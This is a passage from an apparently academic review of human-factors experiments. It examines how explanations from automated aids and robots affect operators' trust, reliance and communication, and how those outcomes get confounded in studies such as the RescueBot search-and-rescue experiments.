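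Reliance is also related to operators' self-confidence. In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray used the simulated pasteurisation plant to study how operators weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in their own skill. Balfe and colleagues report that research with this plant confirmed that operators tend to do the task by hand when they have more confidence in themselves than in the automation. Patton similarly found that participants who could choose whether to use automation in a simulated warehouse used it more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower.

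An explanation could change both an operator's trust in the aid and her confidence in her own judgement. Suppose the vehicle operator rates her trust at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 5. After a month of explanations, her trust has risen to 8, but her self-confidence has also risen to 8 because she has learned how to weigh fuel against time. She no longer trusts the aid more than herself, so she might now reject its advice more often. An experimenter who measured only trust and reliance would conclude that the increase in trust had reduced her reliance.

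Workload can also change reliance without changing trust. The aviators' response to prompts suggests that busy people may accept help because they have little choice. Explanation could therefore affect reliance by raising or lowering workload. There is little evidence on how workload affects trust. Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload and measured both trust and reliance, and their results were inconsistent.

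Finally, an explanation can provide evidence about the decision at hand, as the reasons in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment did.

### Evidence that trust carries an effect

An experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) fits premise 3 better. Participants learned before the task why an aid might make mistakes, so the explanation is less likely to have affected reliance directly by giving them evidence about particular recommendations. Balfe and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that this kind of explanation can maintain both trust and use when automation is unreliable.

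Even so, the explanation may have raised trust and use separately. Someone who learns that an aid's mistakes have an understandable cause may expect fewer of them, or expect to recognise them. That belief could raise their trust rating and also justify using the aid more.

Mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect on another is carried by a third. Applied to reliability, it first estimates how much trust rises when automation is more reliable. It then compares people whose automation was equally reliable to estimate how much more they relied on it for each extra point of trust. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of reliability's effect on reliance that trust might carry. In the earlier example, half a point of trust times 4 acceptances per point gave 2 acceptances.

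Chancey and colleagues did such an analysis in 2017, using the trust questionnaire they had built on Lee and See's theory. According to Patton, trust mediated the effect of reliability on reliance in their study and in two others. This is the strongest support for the view that trust can carry an effect to reliance. But these studies tested the effect of reliability, which people learn about from the automation's successes and failures. An explanation can also show people that a particular recommendation is wrong, so trust might carry much less of the effect of explanation.

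Experimenters can assign people a reliable or unreliable aid but not a level of trust. Participants who trusted the automation more may have relied on it more because they lacked confidence in themselves, and the analysis would then overestimate the effect of trust on reliance.

### General trust and particular recommendations

Appropriate reliance raises a different problem for premise 3. Explanation B in the previous section's example led the operator to accept more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones. If it had only raised or lowered her trust in the aid, she should have accepted more of both kinds or fewer of both. In signal detection terms, general trust should affect c, her readiness to accept advice, whereas explanation B improved d′, her ability to tell right advice from wrong.

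Trust could still improve d′ indirectly, by changing how carefully she checks. An explanation that showed how often the aid leaves out storms might lower her trust, and she might then look at the map before every decision. In the studies Patton reviewed, people who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but this average comes from only two experiments, with 35 and six people. Balfe and colleagues found no such difference among signallers.

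A drone experiment shows more directly that people can change their behaviour in ways that their general level of trust does not predict. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss collisions or to raise false alarms. The researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable, and both reduced trust ratings by a similar amount. Yet participants complied with alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. This was sensible for the same reason as with the engine warnings in the previous section.

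A defender of premise 3 can answer that the ratings were too general. In Lee and See's terms, trust can be specific, so participants may have trusted an aid's alerts but distrusted its silence. If explanation taught the vehicle operator to trust her aid in clear weather but not in storms, it could improve d′ through trust, and a questionnaire about the aid as a whole would not show this.

This answer is reasonable for broad conditions such as storms, but it becomes less informative as trust becomes more specific. Trusting the aid's recommendation on one mission, with one storm in grid square D4, is hard to distinguish from believing that the recommendation is right. People usually accept recommendations they believe are right, so premise 3 would then be true almost by definition and would no longer help a designer choose between making the aid seem trustworthy and making its advice easier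 to check.

Trust, as most questionnaires measure it, may well carry part of the effect of a general explanation given before the task, as Dzindolet and colleagues' result suggests. But it is unlikely to carry the effect of an explanation that exposes a single mistake.

Trust may matter to supervisors even when it hardly changes their choices. Patton argues that an operator who must depend on automation she distrusts is likely to feel more stress and to watch it more closely, leaving less attention for her other tasks. Two vehicle operators could accept the same recommendations, but one might miss a radio message because she is worrying about the aid.

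## Communication between supervisor and automation

An operator's trust rating and her choice of vehicle do not show how she and the aid communicated before she chose. She may have accepted Plan A without comment, or only after asking two questions and correcting the aid about a closed bridge. Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019), in *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, also count nonverbal exchanges as communication, so a click that requests a vehicle's route and an icon that turns red when a vehicle changes course are both messages.

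### Four kinds of message

Most messages between the vehicle operator and her aid are of these kinds:

- The aid volunteers information ("The ground vehicle has left").
- The operator asks for information ("Why the ground vehicle?").
- The operator reports something ("The bridge on the coast road is closed").
- The operator gives an order ("Send the aircraft instead").

The aid also answers the supervisor's questions and may ask its own, such as whether a road is still open. According to Baker and colleagues, Chen and Barnes argue that agents in effective teams must be able to ask questions as well as answer them.

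Reports and orders can serve the same purpose, but an order leaves the aid less to work out. If an operator reports that a bridge is closed, the aid can look for another road, and a ground vehicle might still arrive before an aircraft that has to fly through a storm. The aid does not look for that road if she orders the aircraft to go instead. She may have to give the order anyway, because many aids accept orders but cannot use reports.

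Some messages belong to two kinds. For example, "Why the coast road, when the bridge is closed?" is both a question and a report that the bridge is closed. Researchers who classify messages need a rule for such cases.

### Fewer questions or more corrections

An explanation is itself a message, and it can also change which messages follow. This double role leads to two opposite predictions.

Explanation may reduce communication because it answers questions in advance. *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) lists the steps this saves. Someone who has to ask for information must work out what is missing, form a request, send it, watch for the reply and take it in, while someone who receives the information unprompted only has to notice it and take it in.

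How much time the explanations save depends on how many answer a question the operator would have asked. Suppose the aid explains its recommendation on each of 50 missions, and each explanation takes 10 seconds to read. If she would have asked for a reason on only 12 missions, she spends 380 seconds reading 38 explanations she did not want. Avoiding each of the 12 questions would have to save her about 32 seconds for her to gain any time.

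The second prediction is that explanation increases communication by showing the supervisor what information the automation lacks. When the aid explains that the coast road avoids the storm, an operator who has heard about the bridge realises that the aid lacks this information. She can then report it, and she may need to ask whether the aid's data on other roads is out of date.

Both predictions can be right, because the first mainly concerns questions and the second mainly concerns reports and orders. Explanations reduce the operator's messages only if they remove more questions than they add corrections. For example, if they remove 15 questions and prompt 10 corrections, the operator sends 5 fewer messages. If the researcher also counts the aid's messages, the total will usually rise even then, because one explanation per mission adds 50 messages over 50 missions.

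### What a message count leaves out

Suppose the operator completes 50 missions without explanations, 50 with a fluent paragraph explaining why Plan A is better, and 50 with a short list of the facts the aid used and the facts it lacked, such as which roads were closed.

| | No explanation | Paragraph | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the operator | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Questions | 32 | 20 | 8 |
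| Reports and orders | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Sent before the vehicle left | 28 | 14 | 22 |
| Relevant to the choice of vehicle | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| Led to a better choice of vehicle | 5 | 2 | 12 |

Both explanations cut the supervisor's messages by 40 per cent, but the list helped her to correct the aid, while with the paragraph she still had many of the same questions and made fewer corrections. Anyone judging by message count alone would miss this difference, whether they took fewer messages as a sign of good automation or of poor teamwork.

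The other rows cover the type, timing and relevance of the messages, which the count leaves out. Type shows whether she was seeking or supplying information. Timing matters because a report about a closed bridge is much less useful once the vehicle is on the road, and 10 of the 24 messages she sent with the paragraph came too late. Messages that could not have affected the decision, such as a question about a vehicle under repair, are not relevant.

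The last row is the most useful and the hardest to measure. In a simulator, a researcher can rerun the mission without the operator's report and see whether the aid recommends a different vehicle. For a question, the researcher can record which vehicle the operator favours before and after the answer. Researchers can rarely do either in real operations.

Even the 12 improved choices in the last row need to be compared with the number of missions on which the operator knew something important that the aid lacked. If there were 15 such missions, 12 is an excellent result. If there were 40, she usually did not share what she knew. Researchers should also count how often she wrongly corrected the aid, since an explanation that encourages more corrections may also encourage more wrong ones.

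Baker and colleagues review several ways to analyse communication, including classifying messages by hand, analysing their language with software, mapping who communicates with whom, and analysing voices. They also present a tool that logs messages as a team works. Researchers can use the log to draw a map with thicker lines between members who communicate more. Such a map could show that one person in a large team has become a bottleneck, but for one operator and one aid it would show little more than how many messages each sent the other.

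### Pilots who kept looking when the risk was high

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a 2016 NASA experiment that recorded what 12 airline pilots asked of an automated planner. The pilots acted as ground operators and found new destinations for aircraft that could not land where planned. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft in each. The planner recommended an airport and runway for every aircraft.

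The planner gave its recommendation alone, with the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, or with both that chance and reasons, such as conditions on the way or at the runway. The best option had at least an 80 per cent chance of success for half the aircraft, but only a 40 to 65 per cent chance for the other half.

Sadler and colleagues recorded whether pilots explored other options, either by asking the planner to evaluate another airport or by looking up the weather there. They report that pilots explored more when transparency was low, but this was true only of the low-risk aircraft:

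| Recommendations after which pilots explored | No explanation | Chance of success | Chance of success and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

When the planner showed the chance of success, exploration averaged over all aircraft fell from about 74 to 57 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. This average hides a sensible change in when pilots explored. Without the figure, they explored equally often whether or not the aircraft was in danger, but with it they mostly stopped exploring when the planner reported a safe option and continued when it reported a bad one.

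Exploration barely changed when the planner added reasons to the probability, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that reasons reduce questions. Pilots were also less likely to check the weather or landing chart for the recommended airport when they had the probability, and adding reasons again made no clear difference. Busy pilots apparently needed only the probability to decide where to spend their time.

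Whether the exploration was worthwhile is less clear. By the planner's calculation, the high-risk aircraft never had a better option for the pilots to find. But the pilots could not know this without looking, and confirming that a bad option is the best available is useful if the planner might be wrong. Transparency had no statistically significant effect on how often they followed the recommendation, although Sadler and colleagues summarise their results as showing that it increased agreement. With only 12 pilots, the study could have missed an effect, and agreement was between 73 and 95 per cent in every condition, which left limited room for improvement.

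### A robot that explained its detours

Chiou and colleagues tested the two predictions more directly, in a simulated search of a collapsed building. Each of 60 participants, most of them young adults, acted as navigator for a robot that looked for victims. The navigator watched the robot's camera feed, exchanged text messages with the robot, and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a paper floor plan made before the collapse. Participants had been told that the robot was autonomous, but a trained researcher controlled it and replied with scripted phrases.

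The robot had to depart from its planned route several times in each 20-minute mission, because it met debris or found a gap in a wall. What it said about these detours differed between four groups of 15:

- In the first group it explained every detour unprompted, and answered further questions.
- In the second it explained only if asked.
- In the third it also explained only if asked, but participants had begun their training by asking it a question.
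- In the fourth it never explained. It apologised and said that it was unable to help.

Chiou and colleagues added the third group because most people in pilot tests had not asked the robot anything. An aid that explains itself on request may therefore explain very little. In an older study by Fong and others (2003), operators of a remote robot also asked it no questions, though they usually answered the ones it asked them. They said they could tell how the robot was doing from its behaviour.

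The results support the first prediction. Navigators whose robot explained its detours unprompted asked fewer factual questions, such as which room it was in, than navigators in any other group. They also asked "why" less often than those whose robot explained on request. However, they had the least experience of Minecraft, the video game in which the simulation ran, which could have affected how they communicated. They rated their experience at 3.3 on average on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.7 for the group whose robot explained on request. The robot also sent them more unprompted messages than it sent the group that never received explanations, including routine progress updates that may have answered factual questions they would otherwise have asked.

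The results did not support the second prediction, that explanations would show navigators what information the robot lacked and so lead them to volunteer more. All four groups volunteered about the same amount. However, the task was a weak test of this prediction, because navigators saw the building only through the robot's camera and so probably seldom knew anything useful that the robot did not. The vehicle operator has much more to contribute, because she hears radio reports that never reach her aid.

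Starting the training with a question made people ask more questions, but they asked about the robot's location and progress, not its reasons. The extra questions did not help them. The number of victims found did not differ detectably between any of the groups. Navigators trained to ask drew less accurate maps than those whose robot explained unprompted, but this difference may be due to chance. It came from one of six pairwise comparisons made after an overall test had found no significant difference.

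Chiou and colleagues conclude that a robot should both volunteer explanations and answer questions, and that a moderate amount of explanation works best. Their evidence includes a statistical model in which performance rose and then fell as navigators received more explanations. The pattern was less consistent for messages the robot volunteered. Map accuracy was highest at a moderate number of these messages, but the curve for victims found bent the other way, with no peak in the middle. In the model, performance was also better when navigators volunteered more messages and when robots asked more questions. This doesn't show that the exchange improved performance, because an attentive navigator would probably both send more messages and find more victims.

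The study's findings also depend on its definition of an explanation. Two people classified the messages and agreed almost perfectly, but they counted a message as an explanation only if it answered a "why" question. When the robot explained a detour before anyone asked, they counted this as volunteered information. By their count, the robot that always explained gave fewer explanations than the robot that explained only if asked. The "moderate amount" in the conclusion therefore refers to explanations given on request, and provides little evidence about how many unprompted explanations a robot should give.

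### The cost of one more reply

A supervisor who corrects an aid may want to know that it has understood, but each acknowledgement adds to what the supervisor has to read. Julia Wright and Jessie Chen, who had also worked on the RoboLeader convoy experiment, tested such acknowledgements with two colleagues in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022). Their 32 participants guarded a road and identified approaching people and vehicles while a simulated robot searched a building. The robot also watched the road, and occasionally asked participants whether it had correctly understood who a person was and what that person was doing. Participants could confirm this or choose one of three corrections.

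For 15 participants, the exchange ended with their answer. For the other 17, the robot then said whether it agreed. The reply gave no reasons, so the experiment tested the burden of an extra message, not the effect of explanation.

Participants who received replies answered the robot's questions as accurately as the others, but seem to have done worse at watching the road. They correctly identified 59 per cent of people who entered the area, compared with 73 per cent for the others. When traffic was heavy, they took 6 seconds to identify an armed person, compared with 4 seconds for the others. Only the difference in speed was statistically significant, but the researchers relied on the size of the difference in accuracy because their groups were small. Trust ratings did not differ, although the researchers had expected people to trust a robot less if it could contradict them.

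The replies had no practical benefit to offset this harm, because nothing in the simulation depended on the participants' answers. But a reply such as "Understood, avoiding the bridge" might help the vehicle operator prevent a serious error if the aid had misheard her. Wright and colleagues found that the replies did the most harm in the harder identification tasks, which suggests that an aid should at least keep its replies short when the operator is busy.

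The wording of a machine's messages can also affect whether people trust it and accept its suggestions. Wright and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Rau and others, in which Chinese participants trusted a robot more and accepted more of its suggestions when it made them implicitly rather than explicitly. German participants preferred the explicit robot and were less likely to follow the implicit one. An experiment that compares a polite explanation with a blunt recommendation may therefore measure the effect of politeness as much as the effect of explanation.

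### Asking questions in ordinary language

Since these experiments, large language models have made it practical for supervisors to ask whatever they like in ordinary language. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a conventional display. The 57 participants all knew something about artificial intelligence. Each examined 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones and decided whether the software was right. It was right on 14 of them.

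A third of the participants saw only the software's verdict. Another third had a dashboard that showed which measurements had influenced the verdict, what would have changed it, and what would happen if they altered a value. The rest could get the same kinds of information by asking a language model, which replied in prose and suggested questions to ask. Participants answered once before using what they had been given and once after.

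| Average per participant | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants who could ask questions were the least likely to keep a correct answer when the software gave a different one. They made more correct decisions than those who saw only the verdict, but accepting every verdict would have made them right on 70 per cent of alerts, and the conversation brought almost no benefit beyond that. Trust was nearly the same in the two groups with explanations, at 4.23 with the conversation and 4.20 with the dashboard.

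Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the software's advice easier to accept, while the dashboard encouraged people to inspect the data. This is plausible, and the vehicle aid's fluent paragraph posed the same danger. But the tests they report compare all three groups at once, so they show only that the groups differed somewhere. The gap between 29 and 11 per cent could still be partly due to chance.

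Nguyen and colleagues also do not report how many questions participants asked, or which ones. Someone who asked "Why is this an attack?" would have received clear reasons for a wrong verdict, while someone who asked which measurement counted against that verdict might have found the mistake. Without a record of the questions, we cannot tell whether participants asked too few, asked the wrong ones, or asked good ones and believed poor answers. Participants also examined past alerts, so the experiment cannot show whether a supervisor would have time for a conversation during a flight.

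### Whether trust grows out of exchange

Some researchers would object to treating communication and trust as separate outcomes. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and machines, hold that trust grows out of interdependence. On this view, the vehicle operator comes to trust the aid by working with it on tasks where each depends on the other and learning from these exchanges what she can leave to it.

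In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) review research on trust and argue that work on calibrated trust has concentrated on how automation influences people and neglected how people influence automation. They recommend that designers support a continuing process of trusting rather than try to maximise trust or even calibrate it. In their view, this requires responsivity, meaning that automation adjusts to the people it works with and helps resolve conflicts between their goals and the automation's.

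Suppose two aids each recommend the wrong vehicle on 20 of 100 missions, and on 10 of those the operator knows the fact that the aid left out. The first aid lets her report the fact and then makes a new plan. The second accepts only orders, so she has to work out the better plan herself. Both aids are 80 per cent reliable, and she can get 90 missions right with either. She still has good reason to prefer the first and to feel that she can depend on it, which a theory based only on reliability would not explain.

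*Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a NATO conference paper, accepts that better transfer of information may be the best way to improve some work, but treats this as a narrower problem than working together effectively on complex tasks that need human judgement. An aid could explain every recommendation perfectly and still work poorly with an operator if it kept minimising fuel after the operator had said that only time mattered.

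The experiments on communication offer this view little support so far, but they are not a fair test of it. Trust did not differ between Chiou and colleagues' four groups, although the groups exchanged quite different messages, and it did not change when the robot in the road-guarding experiment replied to its partner. In both experiments, people worked with the robot only briefly and towards a shared goal. The search robot made no mistakes, and the guards' answers had no effect on what happened. Chiou and colleagues suggest that explanations may matter more where goals conflict. None of the experiments let a supervisor's reports and orders change the automation's later behaviour, which is the kind of exchange that should build trust if Johnson, Bradshaw, Chiou and Lee are right.

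Their view that the right kind of exchange produces trust is also a reason to measure communication and trust separately. Nobody can test this view if the exchange itself counts as trust. A researcher who took frequent messages as a sign of trust would find that communication and trust rise together in every experiment, even when the participants' opinion of the automation had not changed.

Messages to the automation are an unreliable sign of trust. A vehicle operator may send the aid ten corrections in a morning because she expects it to use them or because she thinks it cannot be left alone. An operator who sends none may be satisfied, or she may have given up on the aid and be planning the missions herself. NASA's pilots are a small example of this problem. On average, they trusted the planner most when it gave reasons, but they explored other options about as often as when it gave only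 the chance of success.

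## An experiment that measured all three outcomes

Ruben Verhagen and two colleagues recorded trust, reliance and messages for the same people in an online experiment, which they reported in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022). Each of the 72 participants worked with a simulated robot called RescueBot. Each pair had ten minutes to find eight injured victims among 20 healthy ones in nine areas and carry the injured to a drop zone in a set order.

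There were four versions of the robot, and 18 participants worked with each:

- The silent robot sent messages only when it needed help.
- The transparent robot also reported what it was doing and what it had found, for example "Moving to area 3".
- The explaining robot added a reason to each report, for example "to pick up the elderly man".
- The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once, and dropped its less important messages in the last five minutes. It kept giving reasons for its movements.

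All four versions followed the same rules apart from their messages, so differences between the groups should come from the messages or from what participants did in response.

Every participant did the task twice. In the low-interdependence version, the participant and the robot each had four victims to rescue and a separate drop zone. In the high-interdependence version, they shared all eight victims and one drop zone. The robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so it had to ask for help.

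### A teammate, not a supervised system

Participants searched for victims and carried them alongside the robot. The researchers wanted the robot to be an equal team member because the systems in earlier studies had served as assistants. This design limits what the experiment can show about supervisory control, because participants had their own victims to find and the robot made no errors for them to catch.

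The robot gave some advice, such as suggesting that the participant fetch a distant victim because she could move faster, but the reliance score did not measure whether she followed it. The experiment is therefore much more informative about how people divide work with automation than about how they judge its recommendations.

### The measures and the results

The researchers measured the three outcomes as follows:

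- Trust was the average of eight ratings from 1 to 5, on the questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, which participants completed after each task.
- Reliance was the share of victims found first by the participant that the robot then rescued.
- Communication was the number of messages the participant sent to the robot.

Participants sent messages by pressing buttons, which let them report what they had found, say where they would search or whom they would pick up, and answer the robot's questions. They could not ask the robot questions, so the experiment cannot test whether explanations reduce the number of questions people ask.

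For each measure, the researchers ranked all 144 scores, two from each participant. The table shows roughly how likely a random score from one group is to be higher than a random score from the whole set, so 0.50 means the group tended to score neither higher nor lower than the whole set.

| | Silent | Transparent | Explaining | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, low interdependence | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
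| Trust, high interdependence | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reliance, low interdependence | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Reliance, high interdependence | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Messages, low interdependence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Messages, high interdependence | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Trust was clearly higher with each of the three robots that communicated than with the silent one. Giving reasons made no further detectable difference. Some of the increase may come from a single questionnaire item, predictability, because a robot that never says where it is going is hard to rate as predictable. If that rating rose from 2 to 4 and the other seven stayed the same, the average of the eight ratings would rise by 0.25.

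Reliance followed a different pattern. Participants relied more on the explaining and adaptive robots than on the silent one, and more on the adaptive robot than on the transparent one. The researchers conclude that explanations increased reliance, but the most direct test is to compare the explaining and transparent robots, which differed only in whether they gave reasons. Over both tasks, the explaining group scored 0.54 and the transparent group 0.48, and the difference was not significant. The researchers also did not adjust their reliance results for comparing six pairs of groups. With the usual adjustment, only the difference between the adaptive and silent robots would remain significant.

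The number of messages did not differ significantly between the four groups in either task. Participants sent more messages under high interdependence than under low, except when the robot was silent. According to the researchers, people adjust their communication to the task only when the robot communicates too. Answers to the robot's requests for help cannot fully explain the increase, because the silent robot made the same requests.

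The experiment also tested how well participants knew what the robot was doing. The researchers paused each task twice to ask eight questions, such as where the robot was. Under low interdependence, participants with the silent robot answered 18 per cent correctly, compared with 42 to 47 per cent for the other groups. Under high interdependence, the silent robot's group answered 56 per cent correctly, and only the group with the explaining robot did significantly better, at 71 per cent. But participants who received reasons did not rate their understanding significantly higher than those with the transparent robot did.

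Every group knew more about the robot when interdependence was high. The researchers attribute this partly to people paying the robot more attention. However, three of the eight knowledge questions also changed between the tasks. Two of the new questions were about which victims the robot could not carry or identify, and even the silent robot's requests for help hinted at the answers.

### What predicted team performance

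Team performance was the average of three percentages: the time left at the end, the victims rescued, and the victims rescued in the right order. Performance did not differ significantly between the four robots. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how performance varied with each measure when the others were held constant.

The number of messages significantly predicted performance, but trust and reliance did not. Each extra message was associated with an increase in performance of 0.29 percentage points under low interdependence and 0.70 under high interdependence. Performance was also better when participants knew more about what the robot was doing and when they reported less workload. Together, the predictors accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in performance, after adjusting for the number of predictors.

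A participant who finds more victims has more locations to report, so success can lead to more messages as well as the other way round. The regression therefore does not show that getting people to send more messages would improve a team's performance. It also treated a participant's two scores as though they came from different people, which probably made the results look more certain than they were. Because it did not include the robot's communication style, it cannot show whether explanation improved performance by changing what participants told the robot.

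### When a message raises the reliance score

Suppose a participant finds five victims first and the robot rescues two of them. Her reliance score is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent. The score may reflect how willing she was to leave victims to the robot, but the robot's rules make other explanations possible. The explanations below come from analysing the experiment's design, and the researchers do not discuss them.

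When the robot has no location for the next victim, it searches the nearest unsearched area. If the participant has reported the victim's location, the robot goes straight to that area and picks the victim up as soon as it finds them. When it finds a victim without a report, it finishes searching the area before picking them up. A report therefore saves time in two ways and makes the robot more likely to reach the victim before the participant comes back.

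Her score could vary even if her opinion of the robot stayed the same. Suppose she reported two of her five victims, and the robot fetched both. If she had reported neither, the robot might have searched elsewhere while she fetched one of them herself, and her score would have been 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. If she had also reported a third victim that the robot could carry, it might have fetched all three, for a score of 60 per cent.

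Other messages affect the score differently. If she announces that she will pick up a victim herself, the robot moves on to the next one, which keeps her score down. If she announces which area she will search, the robot searches elsewhere and may find a victim that she would otherwise have found first. If she then found four victims first instead of five, and the robot still rescued two of them, her score would rise to 50 per cent, although she had not left it any more victims.

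Explanation could start this process. When the explaining robot found a victim the participant had reported, it said it had done so because she had told it where to look. The transparent robot announced only that it had found the victim. Learning that a report had been useful might encourage her to send more, and the extra reports would raise her reliance score even if her trust did not change.

Participants may often report a location so that the robot will fetch the victim, which would make the report itself an act of reliance. The message count and the reliance score would then partly record the same behaviour, so a rise in both would not be two separate pieces of evidence that explanation works.

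The group results do not suggest that messages alone drove reliance. Under low interdependence, the adaptive robot's group had the highest reliance score and the lowest message score. Messages also rose with interdependence in the three groups whose robots communicated, while reliance fell. But the message totals mix location reports with messages that have the opposite effect or none, so they cannot rule out the overlap. *Data underlying the research project* (2022) is public, so other researchers can examine how the two scores relate across individual participants, though a total would not show which messages each person sent. Verhagen (2022) also published the program in *Software and code for the research project*, so someone could repeat the task with a robot that ignores location reports.

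Part of the fall in reliance under high interdependence was probably due to the design of the tasks. In the low-interdependence task, two of the participant's five victims might have been on the robot's list, so it would rescue them whatever she thought of it. That alone would give her a reliance score of 40 per cent. In the high-interdependence task, the robot could not carry critically injured adults. If two of her five victims were such adults, her score could not exceed 60 per cent even if she left the robot every victim it could carry.

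The researchers suggest that reliance may have fallen under high interdependence because trust fell. The group with the silent robot is evidence against this explanation, because its trust score was 0.23 in both tasks, yet its reliance score dropped from 0.55 to 0.23, about as much as in the other groups.

### Why more reliance was not necessarily better

Even a perfect measure of reliance could not have shown whether the extra reliance was appropriate, because testing that requires a robot that is sometimes wrong. RescueBot asked for help with victims it could not carry or identify, and the researchers stress that it never misidentified a child or failed while carrying an adult. Participants could be too reluctant to use it, but they had no incorrect advice to reject. In the terms used earlier for decision aids, the experiment could produce something like a hit rate but no correct-rejection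 rate.

Leaving a victim to the robot could still waste time, because the robot moved more slowly than the participant, who was already near the victim when she found it. She should have carried the victim herself if she had nothing else to do, but if the next victim in the order was still missing, she might have done better to search while the robot carried this one. The reliance score treats both cases alike, which may be one reason it did not predict team performance.

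### Later experiments by the same group

In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) used a later version of the search task in which the robot adjusted how much it explained. They divided 60 participants among four robots. One robot varied its explanations at random, and the other three adapted them to estimates of the participant's trust, workload or performance.

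The robot that adapted to participants' trust estimated it from how many of its suggestions they had followed or rejected. This method treated reliance as a sign of trust, so the robot would give more reasons to someone who had rejected a suggestion simply because she knew better. Participants with this robot reported more trust than those who received random explanations. Participants whose robot adapted to their workload also reported more trust than the random group, averaging 3.77 out of 5 against 3.43.

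Participants whose robot adapted its explanations to their performance were more satisfied with the explanations than the random group but scored lower, averaging 19.2 points against 25.0. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that the people who were doing worst received the most text and lost time reading it. The paper does not report reliance or messages as outcomes, so it cannot show whether the rise in trust changed either.

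Verhagen's dissertation includes an experiment in which the robot did give wrong advice. While 80 people searched for victims, heavy rain arrived three times. The robot correctly advised them to take shelter from the first and third downpours. Before the second it predicted light rain and advised them to carry on, which cost anyone who did so 10 points. It then apologised and explained that it had misjudged the amount of rain. Participants completed the same eight-item trust questionnaire after each downpour. The dissertation gives average rates of appropriate reliance, which imply the numbers in the first row here:

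| | First advice (right) | Second advice (wrong) | Third advice (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who followed it | 58 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Average trust afterwards, out of 5 | 4.03 | 3.17 | 3.65 |

Trust was lowest shortly before the third piece of advice, yet more people followed that advice than either of the others. The content of the advice probably mattered more than their general opinion of the robot. By then they had seen what they could lose because of the rain, and taking shelter was the cautious choice.

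This experiment comes closest to repeating the 2022 measures, but it did not count messages. Three-quarters of the participants followed the robot's wrong advice, which shows that people can over-rely on such a robot. The experiment varied how much the participant and robot depended on each other and gave everyone the same explanations, so it can't show whether explanation makes over-reliance more or less likely.

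Another simulation in the dissertation, set in firefighting, did vary explanation and was closer to supervisory control. An agent assigned each decision to itself or to the participant, who could overrule the assignment. When the agent explained the possible consequences, participants disagreed with it more and took more decisions back from it, especially in morally sensitive situations.

Explanation reduced reliance in this experiment, whereas it appeared to increase reliance in the 2022 study. The content of the explanations may account for the difference. People who learn that a robot is on its way to pick up the elderly man can do something else, but they have a reason to make a decision themselves if they learn that it could cost a life. Verhagen regards the reduced reliance as a benefit because people took more moral responsibility.

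## Why experiments confound the outcomes and which designs could separate them

In the search-and-rescue experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, a participant could get a higher reliance score by sending the robot more messages, even if she didn't trust it more. Two influences are confounded when they change together, so that researchers can't tell which one had the effect. Experiments on explanation are prone to this because explanations contain information besides reasons, researchers use one outcome to measure another, participants rate several outcomes on similar scales, and the outcomes affect one another during the task.

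### Explanations that add facts and hint at reliability

Suppose the vehicle aid shows some operators only its recommendation, and shows others "Plan A, because the storm makes the aircraft 8 minutes slower". The longer message gives a reason, but it also includes the news that there is a storm and shows that the aid takes the weather into account. An operator who reads it may conclude that the aid is generally thorough. If she then accepts more recommendations, the cause could be the reason itself, the news of the storm, or what she now believes about the aid.

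Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), in *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, point out that earlier experiments typically confounded transparency with reliability. Their own experiment varied the two separately in a simulated coffee factory, where the automation was 65 or 95 per cent reliable and the display had one line or several. Poor reliability lowered trust when the display had several lines, but not when it had one. Kaltenbach and Dolgov suggest that participants with the one-line display could correct errors easily and did not understand the system's history.

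Researchers who tested only the unreliable system would probably have concluded that transparency reduces trust. The result is tentative because it appeared only on the favourably worded statements of one of two trust questionnaires. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of giving reasons, since a longer display can make errors easier to notice without explaining them.

An explanation can change what people count as an error. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people supervise a small robot as it drove across three large grid maps. Participants pressed a button if it entered certain squares, such as those showing comets. Half were also told that the robot was "programmed to avoid the comets". This explains the robot's route, but it also implies that the robot will usually miss the comets and that hitting one is a fault.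 Participants who heard the explanation rated malfunction higher when the robot entered a forbidden square than when it did not. Those who did not hear it gave ratings in between after an error.

### When one outcome stands in for another

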